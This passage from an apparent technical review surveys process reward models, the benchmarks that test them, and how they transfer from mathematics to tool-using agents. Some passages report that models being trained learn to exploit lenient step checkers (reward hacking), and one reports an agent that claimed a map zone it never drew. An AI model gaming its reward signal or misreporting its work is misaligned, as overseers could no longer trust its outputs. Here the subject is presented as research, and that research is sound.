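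The results are also hard to compare because the numbers of samples differ. Lightman and colleagues drew 1,860 solutions per problem, while *Math-Shepherd* drew 256. An agent issuing real refunds cannot make hundreds of attempts and keep the best one. Claims of faster training usually count only updates to the solver, leaving out the work of labelling steps and of training and running the scorer. DeepSeek's objection was partly that this overhead outweighed the benefit.

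The answer key supplies training labels and also determines which method wins. Most of these experiments would therefore show no benefit from a scorer that preferred better reasoning but picked the same answers. Uesato and colleagues did have people read the solutions, and their two solvers differed mainly in ways that checking against the key could not reveal. Yang and colleagues point out that where no key exists, the scores of learned judges are only stand-ins for the real goal.

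The experiments also mostly measure ranking, but an agent needs more than a ranking to decide whether to ask for help. Uesato and colleagues came closer to testing that decision when they let their system decline the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, which cut its error on the rest from 14.1% to 2.7%. Out of 100 questions, that means about 2 wrong answers among the 70 it answered and about 12 among the 30 it declined. The other 18 or so declined questions would have been right, so more than half of the questions passed to a person would have needed no help. Because the cut-off was a share of questions, the scores did not have to be calibrated. Lightman and colleagues found that their large scorer was slightly miscalibrated in favour of approving steps, so when they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if the scorer put the probability of an error above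 20%.

### Proof checkers as step judges

Many hard problems require a proof and have no final answer to check against a key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes proofs and checks them. Its verifier reads a proof and reports the faults it finds. Because the verifier can report faults that aren't there, a second check, called meta-verification, examines the report. Training rewards the proof writer for finding and fixing problems in its own work before it finishes. As the proofs get harder, the system spends more computation on checking them and uses the results as new training labels, without human marking.

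This alternation between improving the writer and improving the verifier addresses a problem in *Math-Shepherd*, where a fixed scorer could not keep up with its solver. It led to strong performance in competition mathematics. But Yang and colleagues warn that solvers and judges in such a loop may adapt to each other while performance by any independent standard fails to improve or declines.

Proof software provides an independent check on each step, and a persuasive explanation doesn't affect the result. In 2026, leading results by AI systems often come with a proof in a language such as Lean, in which every line must follow from axioms and earlier lines by fixed rules. Given 2x − 12 = 6, the software accepts a justified step to 2x = 18 and rejects any attempt to derive 2x = −6.

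Such a checker can check each step exactly because everything that affects the step's validity is written down and the rules cover every case. This also removes the difficulty of combining scores. If each step is certain given the ones before it, every factor in the exact multiplication rule is 1, so the whole proof is certain however long it is.

The guarantee has two limits even in mathematics. The software does not check whether a valid step is useful, so a proof search still needs some estimate of which steps are likely to help complete the proof. It also cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant.

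Researchers are trying to bring some of the reliability of formal verification to scorers that read ordinary mathematical writing. *LeanPRM* trains such a scorer on labels from Lean, and notes that neither human labels like those of PRM800K nor rollout labels like those of *Math-Shepherd* had covered open-ended proofs. It also describes a project that trains scorers on formal reasoning checked by Z3 and Isabelle, then tests them on natural language. Because all these scorers are still learned models, they can make mistakes, and a solver can learn to exploit them.

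Tool use has partial equivalents of a proof checker. The type checks in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* are as exhaustive as one when they check only the structure of the data. A shop could go further and write some of its rules as code. For example, a rule that no refund may exceed the price of the damaged item would always reject the $65 call.

But whether a refund is right depends on facts that can't be derived from rules or axioms. The lamp may have arrived intact, the database may hold an old price, and "damaged" may or may not include a scratch on the base. The agent learns about these things only through observations that may be wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* contrasts agents with mathematics because the correctness of a single agent action is not clear-cut, and researchers have to estimate it from how the task turns out.

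## Error-finding tests on mathematics and other written reasoning

A scorer may rank a solution ending in x = 9 above one ending in x = −3 because it detected the mistake at line 3 of the second solution, or only because −3 seemed an unlikely answer. An answer key can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have built test sets in which someone has marked where each solution goes wrong and the scorer has to find the same place. Scorers that perform similarly at choosing answers differ greatly on these tests, and many mark incorrect steps as correct far too often.

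### Building and scoring a test set

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sources, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which go up to olympiad level. Twelve openly available models wrote the solutions. Some models break their work into many short lines and others into a few long paragraphs, so another model re-divided every solution into logically complete steps. The team took equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers from each source.

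Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the earliest error, which could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing condition that affects the result. They ignored everything after it, because it is hard to say whether a step that follows correctly from a false one is right or wrong. Three annotators marked each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The team discarded any solution on which no three annotators agreed, about 30% of the total. Even among the solutions kept, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with errors, compared with 95.9% of the GSM8K solutions without errors. The discarded solutions were probably among the hardest to judge, so the test may somewhat overstate the scorers' accuracy.

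The predicted location of the error is usually the first step that scores below a threshold, such as the 0.5 used in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). If a scorer gave the four lines of the faulty algebra 0.97, 0.45, 0.06 and 0.05, it would place the error in line 2 and fail the case, even though it gave a much lower score to line 3, where the error is.

The simplest summary is first-error accuracy, the share of all solutions in which the scorer finds the earliest wrong step or correctly reports that there is none. It can mislead when the mix is uneven. Of the 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions, 241 have no error, so a scorer that approved everything would get 24.1%. Zheng and colleagues instead use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the accuracy a on faulty solutions and the accuracy b on flawless ones:

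F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

Approving everything now earns 0, and a scorer with 4% on faulty solutions and 95% on flawless ones earns 7.7.

Both measures are stricter on longer solutions. If a scorer wrongly flags 2% of good steps, each independently, it will pass 90% of flawless five-step solutions but only 67% of flawless twenty-step ones. ProcessBench solutions average between five and nine steps.

### Scores on ProcessBench

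The table gives F1 scores from the original test and from Zhang and colleagues, who released the two Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scorers a month later. The "prompted" models are general language models told to find the first error.

| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (rollout labels) | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
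| Qwen 7B trained on PRM800K (human labels) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

Every scorer did worse on olympiad problems than on school problems, and the early process reward models had the largest drops. Skywork's model lost 50 points between GSM8K and Omni-MATH, while o1-mini lost 11. Zheng and colleagues attribute the prompted models' advantage to the reasoning they write before giving a verdict.

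Small general models have since caught up. *LeanPRM* reports 79.5 for an 8-billion-parameter model before any training on its Lean-derived labels, and that training changed the score by at most 0.4 points. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a general judge that answers "is step k correct?" outperformed Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 73.0 in the same experiment. Without using step labels, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) raised F1 by 8 to 14 points over a prompted judge. It too found that detecting errors was harder than confirming correct work.

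Good labels still help. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the best overall result because it was trained on many labelled steps, while a scorer trained on guessed labels had a very low F1. Results also depend on what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* reports an 8.1-point lead on ProcessBench for a scorer trained on PRM800K, and notes that a harmless missing justification is not an error in ProcessBench but is one under LeanPRM's own labels.

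### What different labels teach a scorer

ProcessBench also shows how often models reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Among solutions with correct final answers, annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH. Uesato and colleagues' view that bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer in mathematics therefore holds for school problems but not for olympiad ones. Rollout labels depend on that view because they are based on the answers that follow a step.

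Zhang and colleagues trained scorers on different kinds of label to compare the effects. They used each scorer to choose among eight solutions to each problem from seven mathematics and science benchmarks, then tested it on ProcessBench.

| Labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollout (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
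| Judgement by a 72B model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The scorer trained on the new rollout labels ranked first at choosing answers and third at finding errors. The one trained on human labels was best at finding errors, despite being trained on the least data. None of the four scorers beat a majority vote at choosing answers, which reached 66.2%. The rollout and model labels can be compared directly because both cover the same 860,000 solutions. The human labels are for solutions written by a different model, so part of their lead may come from the solutions rather than the labelling.

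Problem difficulty explains much of the gap. On GSM8K, the new rollout labels gave the best F1 of the four, 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels. On Omni-MATH, they gave only 19.8, against 36.1 for the model's labels and 44.3 for human labels, even though the human labels cover only MATH problems. The test's definition of the task also favours human labels, because it counts a high score for a bad but repairable line as a miss.

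Zhang and colleagues found that a scorer trained only on solutions where rollout and model labels agreed did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the model's labels alone, despite using less data. Soft and hard labels had performed about equally on the raw data, probably because noise hid the difference, but hard labels were clearly better on the filtered data. The team thinks this is because a soft label below 1 for a perfectly correct step blurs the line between right and wrong. The released scorers use filtered hard labels, and the 7-billion-parameter version raised best-of-8 accuracy to 67.6%. The scorers may have a small advantage on ProcessBench because the same Alibaba group created both, and eight of the twelve models that generated the benchmark's solutions are Alibaba's Qwen models.

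### How best-of-N rewards the wrong behaviour

A best-of-N test can penalise a scorer for correctly detecting an error. If only one of eight attempts reaches the right answer, and that attempt contains a faulty step, a scorer that detects the fault will choose another attempt and lose the point, while a scorer that misses it will gain the point. This situation must be common on hard problems.

ProcessBench contains 259 Omni-MATH solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. Math-Shepherd's scorer located the error in 14.7% of them, the scorer trained on PRM800K in 28.2%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B in 64.5%.

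Zhang and colleagues also checked where each scorer gives its lowest score, because under the minimum or product rule that step largely decides which solution wins. For four published scorers, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. In a seven-step solution, a randomly placed lowest score would fall there about 14% of the time. The final step usually states the answer, so these models were in effect scoring outcomes. Developers who tune a process reward model until its best-of-N result stops improving may well produce an outcome model without noticing.

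Models with nearly equal best-of-8 scores can differ widely at finding errors. The outcome model Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B reached 68.9% in best-of-8, compared with 69.3% for the process model of the same size. On ProcessBench, where the outcome model scored each partial solution as if it were complete, its F1 was 38.9, compared with 78.3 for the process model.

### Different kinds of error

ProcessBench treats all errors alike, whereas *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests nine categories separately, with 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. To make the cases, GPT-4o rewrote fully correct solutions from PRM800K so that each included a particular fault. Two categories cover unnecessary work (redundant steps and circular reasoning). Six cover false statements, contradictions, rules borrowed from the wrong field, confident falsehoods, missing conditions and subtle traps. The ninth contains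 alternative correct solutions, which a scorer should accept. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found the change sound in over 92% of that sample. Artificial faults may still be easier or harder to spot than a model's own mistakes.

The measure, PRMScore, combines the F1 for correct steps with the F1 for wrong ones, and random guessing scores 50. People scored 83.8. The best models, o1-mini and a version of Gemini 2.0 that reasons before answering, each scored 68.8, though o1-mini was tested on only a sample of 394 cases. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 68.2 and Math-Shepherd's scorer 47.0. *LeanPRM* reports 47.6 for the 8-billion-parameter model that reached 79.5 on ProcessBench. That would be worse than guessing on PRMScore, so the figure probably uses another scale.

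Scorers had the most trouble with redundant steps. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen scorer averaged 73.9 on the four categories that test whether a statement is sound, but 50.4 on redundant steps, where people scored 80.2. This fits the padding that reinforcement learning produced in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, since a scorer can't discourage useless steps it doesn't recognise. An agent makes a similar mistake when it repeats the same look-up.

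Song and colleagues also found a strong bias towards accepting steps. ReasonEval-7B, a published scorer, accepted 95.5% of correct steps but caught only 21.2% of wrong ones. One of the scorers trained on rollout labels accepted 95.0% of correct steps and caught 13.0% of wrong ones. GPT-4o was more balanced, at 82.9% and 58.2%.

They report almost no relation between PRMScore and best-of-8 accuracy across seven scorers, with a rank correlation of −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the seven best-of-8 averages all lay between 72.7% and 75.1%, so their order could easily be due to chance. The narrow range does support Zhang and colleagues' complaint that best-of-N hardly distinguishes scorers.

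### How far scores overstate success

A scorer that approves too many steps will also tend to overestimate the chance that a solution succeeds. Park and colleagues measured this for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with six solvers, on 500 MATH problems and 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They stopped each solution after every step, had the solver continue from there eight times, and compared the success rate with the score. The table shows the expected calibration error before and after their correction.

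| Solver | MATH: solved in one attempt | Before | After | AIME: solved in one attempt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 2.7% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 70% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 9.3% | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 80% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 8.9% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 67% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 7.8% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
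| R1-Qwen 7B | 76% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 14.1% | 0.51 | 0.07 |

To separate overstatement from understatement, they used a "positive" Brier score, which counts only the cases where the reward model's score exceeds the success rate. Overstatement made up 92% of the ordinary Brier score for the smallest Llama on MATH, and 97% for R1-Qwen on AIME. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) later used the same measure.

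The error arises partly because the scorer gives the same partial solution the same score whether a weak or a strong solver continues it. Accordingly, the error on MATH is largest for the weakest solvers. Park and colleagues describe this as the general pattern, but their AIME results show the opposite, with the largest errors for the two R1 models, which imitate DeepSeek-R1. Perhaps these models write plausible steps even when their final answer will be wrong, while the small Llama's mistakes are obvious enough to get low scores.

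The correction retrains a small part of the scorer on continuations from 500 MATH training problems. It replaces the single score with three estimates, which the true success rate should fall below in 10%, 50% and 90% of cases. A cautious user can rely on the lowest. Simpler methods, which stretch or shift all scores by one fixed rule, worked less well, particularly on AIME, because the right adjustment depends on the problem and the step.

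The recovery on AIME is less impressive than it looks in the table, because a solver that succeeds 0.4% of the time appears almost perfectly calibrated if the forecast for every attempt is zero. When Park and colleagues gave every range of scores equal weight, regardless of how few cases it held, calibration errors between 0.13 and 0.40 remained on AIME. By that measure, the correction slightly worsened calibration for two of the six solvers on MATH.

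The correction still had a large practical effect. The researchers used the scores to decide how many attempts to make at each problem, up to 64, aiming for a 99% chance that at least one was right. The raw scores were so optimistic that the system made only about one attempt per problem. The smallest Llama then solved 22.8% of the MATH problems, compared with 47.6% when it made all 64 attempts. With corrected scores it solved 46.2% and used 64% of the 64 allowed attempts. On AIME the corrected system saved few attempts, using over 90% of them for every solver.

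*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) refined the method so that the estimate for a higher quantile can never fall below the estimate for a lower one. The refined version improved calibration substantially, but only for scorers that already ranked solutions reliably.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* tests an easier question, whether a judge's estimate of the probability that a step is *valid* matches human labels. This is different from the probability that the solution will succeed. The judge had an AUROC of 0.972 on ProcessBench, and its calibration error fell from 0.073 to 0.011 after correction with 100 labelled examples. A single correction also worked for several subjects, but not for code. So few labels may have been enough because a step's validity doesn't depend on which model continues the solution.

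When a scorer is used for training, it matters whether its errors lean towards approval or rejection. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested this on tasks in which written rules permit or forbid a request, so a program could determine exactly which reasons were right. The model being trained learned to exploit step checkers that erred towards approval, while those that erred towards rejection only weakened the training signal. The experiment covers one 4-billion-parameter model and one family of tasks, with a single run for several conditions. Still, the result is relevant because nearly all the measured biases of process reward models are towards approval.

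### Law, biology and other subjects

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematics-trained scorers on other written subjects. The test used about 2,060 college-level multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the scorers' ratings weighted a vote among the solutions' answers. The table shows the gain over an unweighted vote, in percentage points. The first two scorers were trained only on PRM800K. The VersaPRM scorer is the second of these after further training on all 14 subjects.

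| Subjects | Plain vote | Qwen, PRM800K | Llama, PRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +4.80 | +3.00 | +6.47 |
| Chemistry, physics, engineering, computer science | 56.75% | +1.55 | +1.52 | +4.47 |
| The other nine | 56.69% | +0.40 | +0.86 | +3.31 |
| Law | 35.93% | +0.35 | +0.97 | +7.93 |
| Biology | 75.38% | +0.31 | +1.00 | +4.62 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | +0.34 | +0.47 | +4.30 |
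| History | 49.20% | +0.20 | +0.67 | +1.47 |

The Qwen scorer kept about a third of its mathematics gain in the neighbouring sciences and a twelfth in the nine more distant subjects. The Llama scorer, built on a general model instead of a mathematical one, kept half in the sciences and over a quarter in the distant subjects. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter as well as skill at following an argument. A Qwen scorer given the same further training as VersaPRM did worse, which supports this. Results for individual subjects are imprecise because each has at most 150 questions.

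After further training, VersaPRM gained slightly more in the nine distant subjects than the model it was trained from had gained on mathematics. To check that VersaPRM had not simply learned the style of MMLU-Pro, Zeng and colleagues trained one scorer on the mathematics part of the new data and another on an equal amount of data from a mixture of subjects. The scorer trained on the mixture did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it.

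The training labels came from a 70-billion-parameter model that looked for the first bad step in about 84,000 solutions. When the researchers checked a small sample, they agreed with 83% of the model's approvals and 70% of its rejections. The method depends heavily on showing the model the correct answer and detailed definitions of good and bad steps. Without them, agreement on the approved solutions dropped to 7%.

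These results all measure the choice of answers, so they have the weaknesses that Zhang and colleagues found in best-of-N. On a multiple-choice question, a model can easily pick the right letter for the wrong reason. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists tests of error-finding in other subjects, such as BIG-Bench Mistake, which marks the first logical error in a chain of reasoning, and MR-Ben, which covers seven fields including medicine and code.

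Scorers trained on several subjects may also easily give high scores to wrong solutions. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) trained a standard process reward model on VersaPRM's data and let it choose among 16, 32 and 64 solutions. With more solutions to choose from, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 57.1% in health and from 80.0% to 79.2% in biology. In Lightman and colleagues' mathematics experiments, by contrast, the step scorer's lead grew with the number of solutions.

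*ContextPRM* (2025) tries to avoid the need for subject knowledge by training the scorer to judge whether each step follows coherently from the ones before. It reports consistent gains outside mathematics. But coherence is a risky guide when an early fact may be wrong. If an agent misreads the lamp's price and then refunds the amount it read, its steps are coherent but the refund is wrong.

### From written reasoning to tools

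The refund example is more like a law question than an algebra problem, since the agent applies written rules to particular facts. In law, the two scorers trained on PRM800K gained less than one point, while VersaPRM gained 7.93, its largest gain in any subject. If this pattern holds for agents, a scorer trained only on mathematics should add little in the refund example, and training on labelled agent runs should recover much of the benefit. Those labels will be harder to obtain, because VersaPRM's judge needed the correct answer and many agent tasks have no answer key.

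The calibration results suggest that an agent's scores will be too optimistic, especially on tasks harder than those in the scorer's training data. An agent that asks for help when a score falls below 0.8 would then ask too rarely. Park and colleagues' correction requires repeated continuations from each step, so a shop would have to do this in a simulator. Correcting the probability that a step is valid looks more practical because 100 labels were enough on ProcessBench. However, that correction did not carry over to code, so it may also fail for agents that write and run programs.

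Written tests cannot cover some of the differences between written reasoning and the work of a multi-tool agent. In ProcessBench, PRMBench and MMLU-Pro, no new information arrives between steps, and no step changes anything outside the text. A scorer could do well on all three without ever having compared a $65 refund with the price that a database returned.

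## Step-labelled tests on tool-using agents

Two test sets from 2026 evaluate step scorers on agents that call tools. ToolPRMBench (Li et al., January) asks a scorer to choose between a correct action and a plausible wrong one. AgentProcessBench (Fan et al., March) has human labels for every step of 1,000 agent runs. Both sets include the tools' outputs, so a scorer can, for example, compare a refund with the price in the order record.

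Scorers trained on mathematics did little better than guessing on ToolPRMBench, the most direct test of transfer. General models of the same size did no better, so the test is weaker than it first appears.

### Choosing between two actions

Each of the 984 cases in ToolPRMBench gives the scorer the interaction so far, the tool descriptions and two possible next actions. The cases come from four tests of tool use: BFCL, GTA (general-purpose tools), ToolTalk (tool use in conversation) and ToolSandbox, where an agent's calls change the state of its environment and so affect what later calls can do.

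Li and colleagues collected the wrong actions in two ways. In *offline sampling*, a model is given the correct history up to some step and generates the next action. If this action differs from the reference action in the tool or a key argument, the two form a pair. In the refund example, if a model given the first three steps generated a $65 refund, that wrong call would be paired with the correct $40 call.

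In *online sampling*, which the team used for BFCL and ToolSandbox, the agent attempts the whole task on its own. If it fails, a language model with access to a reference solution identifies the first wrong step and writes a correction. These mistakes are more realistic, but each label is correct only if the language model identified the right step.

In one BFCL case, a user asks an agent to find files with "test" in their names and copy the images and text files among them into a backup folder. In the wrong action, the agent gives the copy tool full file paths. Most copy commands would accept these, but this tool works only within the current folder, so the correct action is to change folder first. The agent understood the request but broke a rule in the tool's description. Algebra has no real equivalent of this mistake, since its rules are the same in every problem.

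The table shows how often each scorer chose the correct action. Guessing would give 50%, and the average gives the four sources equal weight.

| Scorer | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 80.1 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
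| Qwen3-8B | 66.1 | 68.6 | 35.2 | 45.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.4 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 39.7 | 44.8 |
| Llemma-7B scorer (mathematics) | 41.5 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 60.8 | 52.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (mathematics) | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (mathematics) | 29.7 | 69.4 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 50.8 |
| WebShepherd-8B (web browsing) | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
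| ToolPRM, supervised | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| ToolPRM, supervised with critiques | 55.1 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| ToolPRM, reinforcement learning | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

The three mathematics entries averaged 51 to 53%, and the three commercial models, all from 2025, averaged 73 to 75%. The best average, 78.6%, came from a 4-billion-parameter scorer that the team built by training Qwen3-4B on tool calls.

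The ToolPRM scorers were trained only on cases from BFCL and ToolSandbox, so GTA and ToolTalk test them on unfamiliar tools. Qwen3-4B averaged 64.9% on those two sources before this training. Supervised training lowered the average to 51.6%, or 56.0% with critiques, although it greatly improved results on the two familiar sources. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 79.0%. A scorer trained on labelled tool calls could therefore do as badly on unfamiliar tools as one trained on mathematics.

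The team also tried making training pairs with fewer resources, by inserting errors into correct runs. This improved the supervised and reinforcement-learning scorers' results on GTA by more than 22% in relative terms but made little difference on ToolTalk.

To test whether accuracy on ToolPRMBench predicts practical value, Li and colleagues used various scorers to guide a best-of-8 search on GTA and BFCL tasks. Scorers with higher accuracy improved the agents more. Those below 50% often made the agents perform worse than using no scorer, as one would expect if a scorer tends to prefer the wrong call.

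### Is mathematics training the cause?

Li and colleagues conclude that scorers trained on mathematics or web navigation do not transfer directly to tool use. But general models of similar size (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3 8B) averaged between 45% and 54%, and WebShepherd, trained on data from web-browsing agents, was also close to 50%. Among the Qwen3 models, accuracy rose with size, from 43.9% at 1.7 billion parameters to 63.0% at 14 billion. A model with 7 billion parameters may therefore struggle with these cases regardless of its training in mathematics.

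Testing the same model before and after mathematics training would separate the two explanations, but ToolPRMBench does not make this comparison. Its results support only the narrower conclusion that training on tool calls enabled a 4-billion-parameter model to do well, while training on mathematics did not do the same for models nearly twice as large.

The averages also hide large differences between sources. The test split has 445 cases, with 86 to 130 from each source, so a scorer that guessed would usually score within about 10 points of 50% on each one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 29.7% on GTA and 69.4% on ToolTalk, while Math-Shepherd's scorer got 59.3% and 33.6%. These differences are too large to come from guessing. The scorers had consistent preferences that favoured the correct action in one source and the wrong one in another, perhaps because they responded to superficial features such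 as length or wording.

The paper also does not make clear how the mathematics scorers were used to choose between actions. The appendix gives a prompt containing both actions and an instruction to name the better one. A typical mathematics scorer cannot do this, since it only returns a number for each step. The obvious alternative is to score each action separately and choose the one with the higher score, but the paper does not describe this, and the result could depend on how the history and tool descriptions were laid out.

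One of the three may not be a step scorer. ToolPRMBench lists it as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and cites a report on a mathematical language model, whereas the step scorer that Zhang and colleagues released is called Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

#### The puzzle of the BFCL cases

The commercial models were the strongest general models, but they scored only 41 to 46% on BFCL, which is worse than guessing. The ToolPRM scorer trained by reinforcement learning scored 86.4% on BFCL. On the other three sources, the commercial models scored between 70% and 93% and averaged 84 to 85%, while this scorer averaged 76.0%. It therefore ranks first overall only because of BFCL.

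One possible explanation is that the correct and wrong actions look different. In online sampling, an agent produces the wrong action naturally, while a model that can see a reference solution writes the correct one. A judge that prefers natural-looking actions would then often be wrong, and a scorer trained on such pairs could learn to spot the corrections. This cannot be the full explanation, because the ToolSandbox cases came from the same procedure and the commercial models did well on them.

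Wrong labels are another possibility. Online sampling starts from runs that BFCL's checker marked as failures. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 200 runs on BFCL version 4, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 40. In some of these cases, the checker had rejected runs because of punctuation or differences irrelevant to the task. If the BFCL version used for ToolPRMBench has similar faults, some of its "failed" runs contained no mistake, but the annotating model still had to mark one.

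Li and colleagues filtered the cases by having GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash each judge whether the action labelled correct was strictly better. They kept a case if all three models judged that it was, dropped it if all three judged that it wasn't, and had people check some of the rest. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku also appear in the ranking, so the filter should have favoured them by removing cases where they disagreed with the label.

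That makes GPT-5's 44.1% on BFCL even harder to explain. GPT-5 must have approved many labels during filtering and then chosen against them in the test, unless the three judges had disagreed on most of the BFCL cases. The filter's question may have encouraged agreement by identifying the supposedly correct action, whereas the test only presents two options.

People agreed with the labels on 96 of 100 randomly chosen cases that had passed the model filter. About a third of all cases come from BFCL, so even if all four disagreements were in BFCL cases, only about one BFCL label in nine would be wrong, which is too few to push a strong judge below 50%. The format or some systematic difference between the paired actions is a more likely cause of a score that low, though a sample of 100 is too small to be certain.

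#### Newer and larger mathematics scorers

The mathematics scorers in ToolPRMBench were small, and at least Math-Shepherd's was weak even at finding errors in mathematics. Qiu, Du and colleagues (*Rewarding the Scientific Process*, 2026) tested stronger mathematics scorers on agents that analyse data by writing and running code. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model made several attempts at each task in DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, and each scorer chose one. The table gives the percentage of tasks where the chosen attempt was right.

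| Chooser | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted as a judge | 33.1 | 35.3 | 36.9 |
| Math-Shepherd scorer, 7B | 31.6 | 31.6 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.6 | 26.9 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 30.2 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| ThinkPRM, 14B | 33.1 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| GenPRM, 32B | 32.7 | 33.1 | 34.2 |

None of the mathematics scorers beat a majority vote, and the 72-billion-parameter one was about 9 points behind it with 16 attempts. The smaller Qwen scorer got worse as the number of attempts grew, which suggests it gave its highest scores to bad attempts.

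Qiu and colleagues trace the problem to two kinds of step. The first is a failed attempt that gives the agent useful information. For example, an agent may guess the name of a column in a data file, get an error message and then look up the real name. The scorers gave such steps low scores even in runs that ended with the right answer. The second is a silent error, where code runs without complaint but produces the wrong result. In one case, an agent reported drawing a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map and saved the image, but the zone was not there. The scorer approved the step because the code and the message both looked fine.

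When an agent uses tools, the scorer must not penalize every failure or credit every apparent success, two problems that are rare in written derivations. In a separate test, a general model chose better when it could run code to check the agent's work.

This result is better evidence than ToolPRMBench against using mathematics scorers unchanged, because it includes recent scorers and one with 72 billion parameters. Like ToolPRMBench, it lacks a before-and-after comparison of one model. It also measures the choice of final answers, not how often the scorers found the right step.

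### Labelling every step of a run

For AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues took 50 tasks each from HotpotQA, GAIA, BFCL and τ²-bench. Five models of varying strength attempted every task, producing 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps. Two annotators labelled each step as correct (+1), neutral (0) or wrong (−1). They agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, and settled the rest by discussion.

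The annotators could see the official solutions, as well as labels suggested by three language models, and both may have influenced their decisions. The suggestions agreed with the final labels on only 67 to 72% of steps, so the annotators often overruled the models. When a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without any suggestions, its labels matched the originals 84.1% of the time.

The team then gave each complete trajectory to 20 general language models, which labelled every step. The table shows some of the results. Step accuracy is the percentage of all steps that a model labelled correctly.

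| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.3 | 55.0 |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 63.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4 | 42.1 |

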